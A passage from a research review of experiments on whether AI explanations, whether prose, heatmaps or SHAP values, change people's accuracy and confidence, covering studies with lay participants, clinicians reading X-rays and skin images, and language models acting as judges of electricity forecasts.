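People were probably overconfident at the start, since they rated their confidence 3.66 out of 5 but were only 37% accurate. If so, the AI's answer improved their calibration by raising their accuracy without raising their confidence, and the explanation then undid part of that improvement. They still ended up with much higher accuracy than in the first stage and only slightly higher confidence.

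Some of the increase may have come from the extra chance to think, since no group went through a third stage without an explanation. The sample is also small.

Cohen and colleagues found that explanations did not help more when the AI was wrong. In those cases, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. Text and heatmaps did not differ significantly in this respect, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out an important difference.

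The published confidence figures combine text and heatmaps, so either could account for most of the increase. They also combine right and wrong answers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that explanations in general raised confidence without raising accuracy, but it provides little evidence about prose in particular. Even separate figures for text and heatmaps would be hard to interpret, because the two came from different models. DCNet solved 87.9% of a standard set of these puzzles, while Claude solved 10 of the 16 in the experiment.

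When participants' answers to a puzzle differed from the AI's, those who had been least confident before seeing its answer adopted it 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who had been most confident. Relying on confidence in this way would help if people were surest when they were right, but otherwise it would make them ignore good advice.

### Adding prose to a heatmap

Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, made the comparison that the three-stage experiment lacks. Participants identified dog breeds with the help of a model whose predictions came with either a heatmap alone or a heatmap and a narrative written by GPT-4o. Every participant saw both correct and incorrect predictions with each type of explanation.

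The narratives raised people's confidence, especially when the model was right, but did not improve their overall accuracy. People also accepted wrong predictions more often when they had a narrative.

These results are mixed. If people's confidence rose more when the model was right, it became a better sign of whether to believe the model. But the narratives also led people to accept more of the model's wrong predictions, and confidence in those predictions matters most for calibration. Naiseh and colleagues' abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so the harm from these errors cannot be weighed against the gain in confidence when the model was right.

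A narrative could be more persuasive than a heatmap because it is more specific. A heatmap highlighting a dog's face is compatible with several breeds, while a narrative can name the ears or markings that fit the predicted breed, even if the model did not use them. The experiment tested narratives only alongside heatmaps, so it shows what prose adds to a heatmap, not which works better alone. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested text, heatmaps and their combination on clinicians.

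### When readers can check the argument

Cohen and colleagues' other two experiments suggest that the effect of prose depends on the task. The researchers did not record confidence in these experiments, but they measured agreement, the share of the AI's right answers that people accepted, and recovery, the share of its wrong answers that people replaced with the correct one. Replacing a wrong answer with another wrong answer does not count as recovery.

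The first of these experiments used the visual puzzles again, with 100 students in five groups of 20. The second, with 80 students, used questions about short verbal arguments from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each person answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. ChatGPT-5 supplied the LSAT answers.

| Task and help | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
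|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and text | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: answer and language-model text | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: answer and expert's text | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, text had the lowest recovery rate of any kind of help, though the differences in recovery between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The groups also worked on different sets of puzzles, because the researchers had to find six right and four wrong answers for each model, so differences in puzzle difficulty may explain some of the gap. Students without AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right, compared with between 53.5% and 60.5% for those with AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text, heatmaps,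 probabilities and the answer alone.

On the LSAT questions, the language model's text helped people accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 24 points higher than with the AI's answer alone, and higher than the AI's own accuracy of 60%. This is the clearest benefit of prose in any of these experiments.

The benefit for wrong answers is less certain than the benefit overall. Cohen and colleagues print the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error. Each group faced 80 wrong answers, and people corrected 38 of them (fewer than half) with the text and 22 with the answer alone. If the responses were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. A test across all four groups gives a p-value of about 0.07.

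The contrast may arise partly because LSAT questions and their explanations are both in words. A reader can compare a sentence in the explanation with a sentence in the argument and see whether one follows from the other. A reader checking an explanation of a visual puzzle has to turn the description back into shapes and positions. Claude also had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, and the researchers had to give it the counts.

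The explanations also differed in content. The researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice in each puzzle, but they asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on every option in each LSAT question. The LSAT explanations therefore gave readers who doubted the AI's answer material for judging the alternatives, much as an explanation that argues both sides would. The experiments also used different models and participants, so they cannot show which difference mattered.

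Gor and colleagues found a link between citing clues from the question and better decisions, which somewhat supports the idea that text people can check is more useful.

But being able to check an explanation is not enough. In Pafla, Larson and Hancock's *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), 136 people judged answers to questions about a short passage shown on the same screen. When asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death, the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The passage does say that he was declared the founder after his death, but the title was Khagan.

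Each person judged four right and four wrong answers. Some participants saw words highlighted in the passage, by a feature-attribution method or by another person. Others read an explanation by ChatGPT or by a person, or a sentence copied or paraphrased from the passage. Two groups had no explanation. Text and highlighting went with different questions, so each needs its own comparison group:

| Explanation | Correct judgments |
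|---|---|
| *Questions with text explanations* | |
| None | 72.5% |
| Person's explanation | 76.7% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 67.5% |
| Sentence from the passage | 67.5% |
| *Questions with highlighting* | |
| None | 79.2% |
| Integrated gradients (a feature-attribution method) | 80.8% |
| Conservative LRP (another such method) | 72.5% |
| Person's highlighting | 71.9% |
| Only the AI's answer highlighted | 71.7% |

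None of the differences within either set of questions was significant. The passage was short, and most people could find the answer without help, so an explanation added little. The LSAT students also had the full argument, but it was hard to follow. ChatGPT was also instructed here to explain why the given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

Participants rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 100. Across all groups, confidence correlated only weakly with correctness (0.15). If the ratings followed bell curves with the same spread for right and wrong judgments, this would correspond to an AUC of about 0.60, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for people reading default explanations. The correlation pools people, questions and types of explanation, and Pafla and colleagues do not report confidence by type, so we can't tell whether text or highlighting made confidence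 a better guide to correctness.

Participants erred mostly by accepting the AI's wrong answers. They accepted 95% of its right answers but rejected only 52% of its wrong ones. Those who trusted the AI more performed worse (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). These correlations partly reflect the experiment's design, because suspicion is more useful when the AI is wrong half the time. With a more accurate AI, the same suspicion could have led people to reject many right answers.

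### The studies side by side

The table lists the main studies, with what each one recorded about people's own confidence.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Confidence measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weerts and colleagues | 159 | SHAP or no SHAP, with the model's confidence shown | None | No significant change in accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, SHAP experiment | 9 with SHAP, 18 for comparison | SHAP, model's confidence or prediction alone | None | SHAP did not help people rely on the model when it was more certain |
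| Papantonis and Belle | 112 | SHAP added to the model's confidence and error rates | 1–7, before help only | Better understanding; effect on confidence unknown |
| Silva and colleagues | 286 | Sentence, table of relevance scores, five other types or none | None; agreement with each suggestion | Sentence and table had nearly the same effect |
| Cohen and colleagues, three stages | 27 | Before and after text or a heatmap | 1–5, at each stage | Confidence rose by 0.20; accuracy did not |
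| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | 100 | Text, heatmap, probabilities, answer alone or no AI | None | Text had the lowest recovery, but differences were not significant |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | 80 | Two kinds of text, probabilities or answer alone | None | Language-model text gave the highest accuracy and recovery |
| Naiseh and colleagues | – | Heatmap with or without a narrative | Ratings | Confidence rose, accuracy did not, and people accepted more wrong predictions |
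| Pafla and colleagues | 136 | Text, highlighting or none | 0–100, for each judgment | Confidence weakly related to correctness (r = 0.15), all types combined |

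## Experiments with clinicians

Clinicians can compare an explanation of a diagnosis with what they already know, so they should be harder to mislead than most people in the experiments on exam questions and dog breeds, but the evidence that they are is weak. Doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays made more mistakes when wrong advice came with a prose explanation than when it came with a heatmap. Primary care doctors diagnosing skin conditions seemed to resist wrong advice, but the scoring would have hidden much of its influence on them.

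### Chest X-rays with prose, a heatmap or both

In *Fool Me Once?*, Maxime Kayser and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students to read 80 chest X-rays each. All had training in reading X-rays, but none were specialist radiologists. Each X-ray came with some context about the patient and one finding suggested by an AI, such as pneumonia. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

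Each participant read 20 X-rays in each of four conditions, in random order: the AI's advice alone, advice with a heatmap, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. Participants thought each condition used a different AI, but the same network classified every image. The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so they had a radiologist's tone and hedges.

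Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers analyzed correct and incorrect advice separately. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower with prose alone than with prose and a heatmap, and 6.2 points lower than with a heatmap alone.

Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had only prose explanations, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. They accepted too many of the AI's wrong suggestions, although their overall rate of agreement was not too high, since the AI was right 70% of the time.

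### When a good explanation supports a wrong diagnosis

Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its information was clinically correct. The ratings do not measure whether the explanation was faithful to the network's reasoning. An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis, because different diseases can look alike.

Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating and named the four combinations:

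| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing: the flaws help the reader notice the error | Misleading: sound details support a wrong finding |
| AI right | Confusing: the flaws make a right finding look doubtful | Convincing: sound details support a right finding |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave highly rated explanations, and participants tended to agree with it. In another, it wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung (atelectasis), and its poor explanations helped participants see the mistake.

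Misleading prose did the most harm. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI with a prose explanation than with none. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that prose increases overreliance, because the 7.3- and 6.2-point differences compare prose with other explanations, not with the advice alone.

Prose had the opposite effect when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Participants were 6.6 points more accurate with prose than with a heatmap, and 5.7 points more accurate than with the two together. This gain need not reflect better understanding, because agreeing with the AI regardless of the explanation's quality would produce the same result.

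Prose and a heatmap together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, so that the explanation was either revealing or convincing. In these cases, the researchers' statistical model estimated accuracy at 76.5% with prose alone, and the differences they report imply about 77% with no explanation, 79% with a heatmap and 84% with both. When the explanation was misleading or confusing, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with a heatmap and by 3.9 points with both, although the second decline narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding a heatmap therefore reduced the danger of prose but did not remove it.

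Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may trust prose too much because it sounds assertive and human. In their experiment, the quality of an explanation affected participants' accuracy less with prose than with a heatmap. A trained reader can see at once that a heatmap has highlighted an irrelevant part of the chest, and poor heatmaps did help participants notice the AI's errors. A fluent sentence about a faint shadow may sound reasonable until the reader looks for the shadow. Adding a heatmap shows the reader where to look, which may be why the combination did not cause the same overreliance. The experiment did not test this directly, and several of the differences are significant only at the 5% level, before any adjustment for the number of comparisons.

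Participants' preferences did not match these results. On average, they ranked prose alone first and heatmaps last, below no explanation at all. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with prose, although the two were equally accurate.

### "Maybe present" and "definitely present"

Participants answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present" for each suggested finding. The researchers calculated how often people who thought the finding was present chose "definitely". This share did not vary significantly with the type of explanation, and it was highest when the AI was right and the explanation was good.

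Participants who said a finding was present were correct only if the AI was right, so this result suggests their certainty was somewhat related to correctness. But it does not show whether prose strengthened or weakened that relation. The measure is also coarse, because "not present" has no degrees of certainty and "maybe" is not a probability. The experiment therefore shows how prose affected clinicians' decisions, but not how it affected their calibration.

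### Lay people and skin cancer

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested lay people and doctors and asked both groups about their confidence. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and DHInsights' report on the published version, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives the same main figures.

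In the lay experiment, 623 participants each decided whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten photographs and wrong on two. Each participant saw its predictions with either the model's confidence alone, a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text explanation. Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the prediction, while others saw the prediction first.

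The researchers' own model diagnosed each photograph, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and asked for the reasons in short bullet points. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made its tone more confident. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V still gave reasons for it. For one unusual but harmless mole, it wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a warning sign of melanoma.

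The table shows how much accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points:

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Neither differed significantly from the corresponding change when people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, but text significantly widened the gap between the gain and the loss, from 23.2 to 34.5 points. Lay people followed the AI more when it gave reasons, which helped on average because the AI was usually right. If these effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, text would be better than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

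Lay people also had trouble recognising poor explanations. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated its explanation as poor, text still improved accuracy more than a heatmap or similar images did. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented clinical signs. More often, the explanations listed standard warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see in the photograph. A lay reader looking for an "irregular border" could find one in almost any mole.

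### Did the doctors resist wrong advice?

The other main experiment included 153 primary care doctors with an average of six years in practice. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and its help raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points.

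The doctors' accuracy rose least with text, by 17.7 points, compared with 21.0 with similar images, 21.6 with a heatmap and 25.8 with the prediction and the model's confidence. The difference between 17.7 and 25.8 was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. In an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe likewise reports that incorrect AI assistance did not mislead clinicians.

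The accuracy figures cannot establish this. Lay people were right about 70% of the time without help, so bad advice could lower their accuracy a lot. Doctors were right so rarely without help that bad advice could lower their accuracy by only about 11 points, assuming the cases the AI got wrong were as hard for them as the rest.

Scoring open-ended answers as right or wrong can also hide the influence of bad advice. Suppose a doctor mistakes a Lyme disease rash for ringworm, then changes her answer to psoriasis because the AI wrongly suggests it. Her score stays the same because both answers are wrong. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, accepting a wrong suggestion always counted as an error. A better measure would be how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

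The researchers tried to separate expertise from task difficulty by giving the same photographs to 320 medical students. They called participants who answered correctly only when the AI was right "deferential". After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors, and 7.3 points lower among people who said they knew more about skin disease.

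But this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. A doctor who ignored the AI would still count as deferential if she misdiagnosed all two or three of the cases that the AI got wrong. If her accuracy on those cases were 11.5%, this would happen about three-quarters of the time. Students may have scored as more deferential just because they could diagnose fewer of those cases themselves.

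The timing of the advice may matter too. When doctors saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, the share who counted as deferential rose most with text, by 19 points. The doctors were randomly assigned to see the advice first or second, so differences in knowledge are a less likely explanation here. However, the eight groups averaged 19 doctors each, so 19 points is only three or four people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, presents this as a limit on the doctors' resistance, but the result should first be repeated with more doctors.

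### What happened to their confidence

Participants rated their confidence with and without the AI's help. The table compares the changes in confidence, in percentage points of the rating scale, with the changes in accuracy.

| Shown with the prediction | Lay confidence | Lay accuracy | Doctors' confidence | Doctors' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence only | +1.8 | +4.8 | +1.8 | +25.8 |
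| Heatmap | +0.8 | +5.5 | +2.8 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +1.3 | +6.3 | +2.4 | +21.0 |
| Text | +1.9 | +7.7 | +3.5 | +17.7 |

Text explanations raised lay people's confidence no more than the prediction alone did, whereas in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations clearly raised confidence in both right and wrong answers. Doctors' confidence rose most with text explanations, but not significantly more than with the prediction alone.

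These averages combine right and wrong diagnoses. Zewe reports that lay people were more confident in their wrong answers when they had text. The 2025 version of the study gives less direct evidence. When the AI was wrong, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was significantly lower with text than with the other kinds of help. That could happen because people became surer of wrong answers, less sure of right ones, or both.

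For doctors, the correlation instead rose from 0.08 without AI to 0.49 with text, which Xu and colleagues describe as better calibration. DHInsights interprets this as doctors having a better sense of when to be confident and when to be cautious.

The p-values printed with the two correlations imply about 26 data points with text and 96 without AI, so each point is probably one doctor's average. If so, the correlation compares doctors with each other and does not show that any of them could tell her right diagnoses from her wrong ones. With 26 doctors, the correlation of 0.49 is also compatible with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.74.

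A correlation also leaves out the level of confidence. If the confidence scale can be treated as a probability, and the doctors were overconfident both before and after the AI's help, their overconfidence fell by about 14 points with text (17.7 − 3.5) and by about 24 points with the prediction alone (25.8 − 1.8). Initial overconfidence seems plausible, since only 11.5% of their first diagnoses were right. By this measure, the doctors who saw no explanation improved more.

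Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with text than with the other explanations. This result rests on very little data. Twenty-six doctors would have seen about 65 wrong predictions in total, and at their unaided accuracy they would have diagnosed only seven or eight of those cases correctly.

### Dermatologists' confidence

Dermatologists should be better able than primary care doctors to check an explanation of a skin diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) gave dermatologists written explanations that named features dermatologists use to distinguish melanomas from moles, with highlighting to show where those features were in the image.

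In the study's three phases, the dermatologists diagnosed images without AI, then with an AI's predictions, then with predictions and explanations. In the 2023 preprint, their average confidence was 6.66 out of 10 without AI and 7.52 with predictions, and explanations increased it significantly further. These averages combine right and wrong diagnoses, so they cannot show whether calibration improved.

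In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists, who each diagnosed 16 images with the AI's predictions and then again with explanations added. Adding explanations raised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, from 79.9% to 82.7%. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The researchers warn that self-reported confidence can reflect a desire to meet expectations.

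Part of this gain may have come from seeing the images a second time. If the explanations caused the rest, some increase in confidence would be justified, but the accuracy figures cannot show how much. The result fits the chest X-ray experiment, where text also worked best when readers could see which part of the image it referred to. Neither dermatology study tested text without highlighted regions.

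*Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) reports confidence separately for right and wrong advice, although its explanations were artificial example images instead of prose. Participants judged ten classifications, the sixth of which was deliberately wrong. Medical experts' confidence averaged 78% for the first five, 56% for the wrong one and 64% for the last four. Across all participants, confidence did not fall significantly after the error.

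This suggests that medical training helped people notice the mistake. But one wrong classification is very little evidence, and the image may simply have been difficult. Even before they saw the explanations, participants were less confident about the sixth image than about any other.

### Explaining SHAP values to clinicians

Clinicians may need prose to understand a feature attribution. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which concerns patients with the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians did not understand SHAP values well enough without an additional verbal explanation. Better understanding could help clinicians find errors, but it could also make a wrong prediction more persuasive.

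In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists rated reports in which a language model described SHAP values for heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the predictions, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. All 12 saw the same reports, so the survey does not show whether the prose added anything to the SHAP values. It also did not measure confidence in individual diagnoses. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* similarly measured nurses' and physicians' trust in a model, their understanding and the explanations' influence on them.

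### Use in a working hospital system

All the diagnostic experiments described here used selected images and artificial tasks. The doctors in Xu and colleagues' study, for example, could not see the patient's medical history or examine the patient. In practice, a doctor might notice from the history or an examination that a plausible explanation was wrong.

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports on a system in actual use, though the system assigned nurses' shifts rather than diagnosing patients, and used SHAP to explain its decisions. Of 156 nurses, 82 regularly looked at the explanations, and those who used them more tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46). The researchers acknowledge that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to read the explanations. They recorded how often nurses viewed the explanations but did not test whether the nurses understood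 them.

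## Experiments with language models in place of people

Lukassen and colleagues tested SHAP values alone against SHAP values plus prose, and reported confidence separately for right and wrong judgments. The experiments with people lack this comparison. In this study, two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made all 2,730 judgments.

The forecasts were of one household's weekly electricity use. The two models that stood in for human judges had also written the explanations, each covering all 60 test weeks. Each model judged forecasts using both its own explanations and the other model's, so the conditions with prose have twice as many judgments as those without. The instructions described the judges as having a limited background in machine learning and statistics. For each forecast, they gave an answer, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason.

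The researchers set the judges to always give their most probable response, so repeating a question would have produced much the same answer. In effect, the experiments had 60 weeks and two participants. The p-values indicate whether a result would hold for other weeks, not whether it would hold for other judges.

### The five tasks

- **Error size.** The judge estimated whether the forecast was off by less than 5%, 5% to 15%, 15% to 30%, or more. The information ranged from the nine feature values alone to the features, SHAP values, statistics on the model's past errors and prose.
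- **Placebo test.** The task was the same, but some of the prose belonged to a different week.
- **Counterfactual simulation.** The researchers changed the three features with the largest SHAP values. The judge predicted whether the forecast would rise by more than 5%, fall by more than 5% or stay about the same.
- **Learning from examples.** The judge studied five earlier weeks and their true outcomes, with or without prose, and then estimated the error for the next week without prose.
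- **Altered inputs.** The judge decided whether a forecast was reliable. In some cases, the researchers had replaced the household's past electricity use with implausible values.

The table compares conditions that differ only in whether the judges had the correct prose.

| Task | Accuracy without prose | Accuracy with prose | Confidence without prose | Confidence with prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
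| Error size | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Learning from examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Reliability, normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Reliability, altered inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that prose did not improve accuracy on any task but inflated confidence. The evidence for inflated confidence comes almost entirely from the placebo test, the only task in which correct prose raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002). The same comparison in the first row, with the same weeks and judges, showed no significant difference (p = 0.62).

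The accuracy results don't rule out a benefit. In counterfactual simulation, for example, the 95% interval for the effect of prose runs from a 21% reduction in the odds of a right answer to more than a doubling. The researchers also tested whether the effects on accuracy were small enough to ignore, which required at least 95% of the estimated probability to lie in a narrow band around zero. In the first four tasks, no more than 35% lay in that band for any estimate of the effect of correct prose.

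### Confidence in counterfactual simulation

This task gives the best evidence that prose can improve discrimination. For the week of 9 November 2009, the changed features would be the week of the year and the electricity use one and six weeks earlier. Both groups of judgments were based on the SHAP values and error statistics for the original forecast, and one group was also based on the prose about it.

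| Shown | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Somers' D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP only | 4.016 | 3.911 | 0.089 |
| SHAP plus prose | 4.129 | 3.822 | 0.259 |

With prose explanations, confidence was higher in right answers and lower in wrong ones, which is what a useful explanation should achieve. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with people, however, explanations raised confidence in both right and wrong answers.

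The values of D follow from the number of right answers at each confidence level:

| Confidence | SHAP only | SHAP plus prose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 of 22 (41%) | 9 of 38 (24%) |
| 4 | 45 of 80 (56%) | 103 of 164 (63%) |
| 5 | 10 of 18 (56%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |

With prose, there were 139 right answers and 101 wrong ones, which make 14,039 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 5,417 pairs. In 2,987 of these (103 × 29), the right answer is at 4 and the wrong one at 3, and in the other 2,430 (27 × 90), the right answer is at 5 and the wrong one at 3 or 4. The wrong answer has the higher confidence in 1,781 pairs (9 × 72 + 103 × 11), and the rest are ties. D is (5,417 − 1,781) / 14,039 = 0.259. With SHAP only, the same calculation gives (1,065 − 747) / 3,584 = 0.089. These values correspond to AUCs of 0.63 and 0.54.

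Even with prose, the judges gave 71% of their wrong answers a confidence of 4 or 5, compared with 77% for SHAP only.

The improvement is statistically significant in one test but not in another. In the main text, Lukassen and colleagues report a significant interaction between correctness and condition (p = 0.019), but they give no table of estimates for it. A different regression in the appendix predicts correctness from confidence. In that model, each extra point of confidence multiplies the odds of being right by 2.4 with prose and by 0.94 with SHAP only, but the difference between the slopes is not significant (p = 0.095).

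Comparing the two D values directly gives a result similar to the one in the appendix. If all 360 judgments were independent, the difference of 0.17 would have a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.38. This interval is only a rough guide because each week appears six times, so the judgments are not independent.

Pooling the two judges did not create the effect. DeepSeek-R1 was right more often than GPT-4o, but their average confidence was so similar that adjusting for the difference barely changes the confidence gap between right and wrong answers. The gap goes from 0.31 to 0.30 with prose and from 0.10 to 0.11 without it.

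The other tasks do not show a comparable improvement. With prose, D rose from −0.03 to 0.04 when judges estimated error size and from −0.06 to 0.00 in the placebo test, but it fell slightly, from −0.09 to −0.14, when they learned from examples. Because only one of several comparisons gave a promising result, that result needs to be replicated, especially as accuracy in counterfactual simulation did not change significantly (p = 0.27).

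### Confidence in estimates of error size

The error-size task appears to show the opposite effect, with confidence in wrong answers rising as judges received more information:

| Shown | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Somers' D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 3.14 | 3.46 | −0.31 |
| Features and SHAP | 3.30 | 3.49 | −0.18 |
| Features and error statistics | 3.53 | 3.48 | 0.05 |
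| Features, SHAP and error statistics | 3.80 | 3.83 | −0.03 |
| All of these plus prose | 3.94 | 3.90 | 0.04 |

Prose accounts for little of the rise in confidence in wrong answers. Confidence in them rose by 0.44 points from the first row to the last, and 0.36 points of the increase came from adding SHAP values and error statistics. Adding prose in the final step raised confidence by 0.07 points in wrong answers and 0.14 in right ones. Its overall effect on confidence was not significant.

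Lukassen and colleagues also cite a significant interaction between correctness and condition as evidence of growing overconfidence. But the interaction only shows that confidence changed by different amounts for right and wrong answers, and it rose by 0.80 points for right answers, nearly twice as much as for wrong ones. The judges were initially more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, and by the end their confidence was almost unrelated to correctness. Their discrimination therefore improved, even though they also became more confident in wrong answers.

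The accuracy figures for this task count 95 of the 720 judgments as wrong because the response contained no usable confidence rating. Such responses were more common with prose (16%) than with the same information without prose (11%). Leaving them out raises accuracy to 46.5% with prose and 46.7% without, so the apparent loss from adding prose shrinks from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2. The confidence averages already exclude these cases.

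### Prose from the wrong week

For the placebo test, the researchers paired each week with prose about another week. If judges became more confident because the explanation gave them relevant reasons, the mismatched prose should not have had the same effect.

| Shown | Accuracy | Mean confidence | DeepSeek-R1's confidence | GPT-4o's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prose | 45.0% | 3.81 | 3.62 | 4.00 |
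| Prose for this week | 47.9% | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Prose for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content, because the effects of real and placebo prose did not differ significantly (p = 0.12). This does not prove that the two had the same effect. On the regression's log-odds scale, real prose raised confidence by 1.10, which was 0.42 more than placebo prose did (95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.95). The placebo could therefore have been as effective as the real prose, or had almost no effect. Its effect compared with no prose narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

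The researchers formally tested whether real and placebo prose led to equivalent accuracy, but they did not run the same test for confidence. The difference in accuracy had a 43% probability of falling within the range they considered negligible, far short of the 95% they required.

The judges also responded differently, which the averages do not show. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose by 0.28 with real prose and by 0.09 with the placebo, which suggests that content mattered. GPT-4o's confidence did not change with real prose and rose by 0.09 with the placebo.

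The two kinds of prose also changed the ratings differently. The judges gave a confidence of 4 or 5 to 81% of their answers without prose, 94% with real prose and 84% with the placebo. The placebo raised the average partly through 15 ratings of 5, only two of which went to correct answers.

Like the November example, the placebo could include the forecasting model's overall error statistics. These were the same every week, so they were still relevant and could have raised the judge's confidence. The placebo could also have lowered confidence, because its figures for the forecast and the SHAP values conflicted with those the judge had.

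### Altered inputs

Prose did the clearest harm when the inputs were wrong. For cold-season weeks, the researchers replaced the previous week's electricity use with about 51 kWh, a fifth below the lowest value in the data. For warm-season weeks, they replaced it with about 328 kWh, a fifth above the highest. They changed the six earlier weeks similarly, then produced new forecasts, SHAP values and prose. The prose described the misleading attributions as if they made sense.

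With prose, the judges called 15% of these forecasts unreliable, compared with 30% without it. The effect of prose differed significantly between normal and altered inputs (p = 0.002).

One judge, DeepSeek-R1, made nearly all the detections. It flagged 55% of the altered forecasts without prose and 29% with it, while GPT-4o flagged 5% and 0.8%. The finding that prose reduces detection is fairly strong for DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-4o flagged so few forecasts without prose that its rate could not fall much.

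Prose also made the judges less likely to reject normal forecasts. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly called 10% of them unreliable without prose and 3.3% with it. Its d′, a measure of how well it separated altered inputs from normal ones, was 1.41 without prose and 1.29 with it. These values are rough because they rest on only six false alarms without prose and four with it. Still, prose seems to have mostly made DeepSeek-R1 more willing to call any forecast reliable, with much less effect on its ability to tell altered inputs from normal ones. That would still be harmful where missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm.

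The judges were also more confident when they missed an altered input than when they caught one. Without prose, their mean confidence was 3.96 when wrong and 3.47 when right; with prose, it was 3.95 and 3.56. Prose led to more misses but did not make the judges more confident in them.

This inversion arose because the judges were more confident when they answered "reliable" (about 4 on average) than when they answered "unreliable" (about 3.5). For altered inputs, "unreliable" was always the right answer, so confidence was higher in wrong answers. For normal inputs, the same pattern made confidence look informative, with a D of 0.16 without prose and 0.74 with it, though these values depend on only six and four errors, respectively. When normal and altered inputs are combined, D is −0.08 without prose and 0.01 with it, so confidence hardly helped to identify errors in either condition.

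### Do stand-in judges answer as people do?

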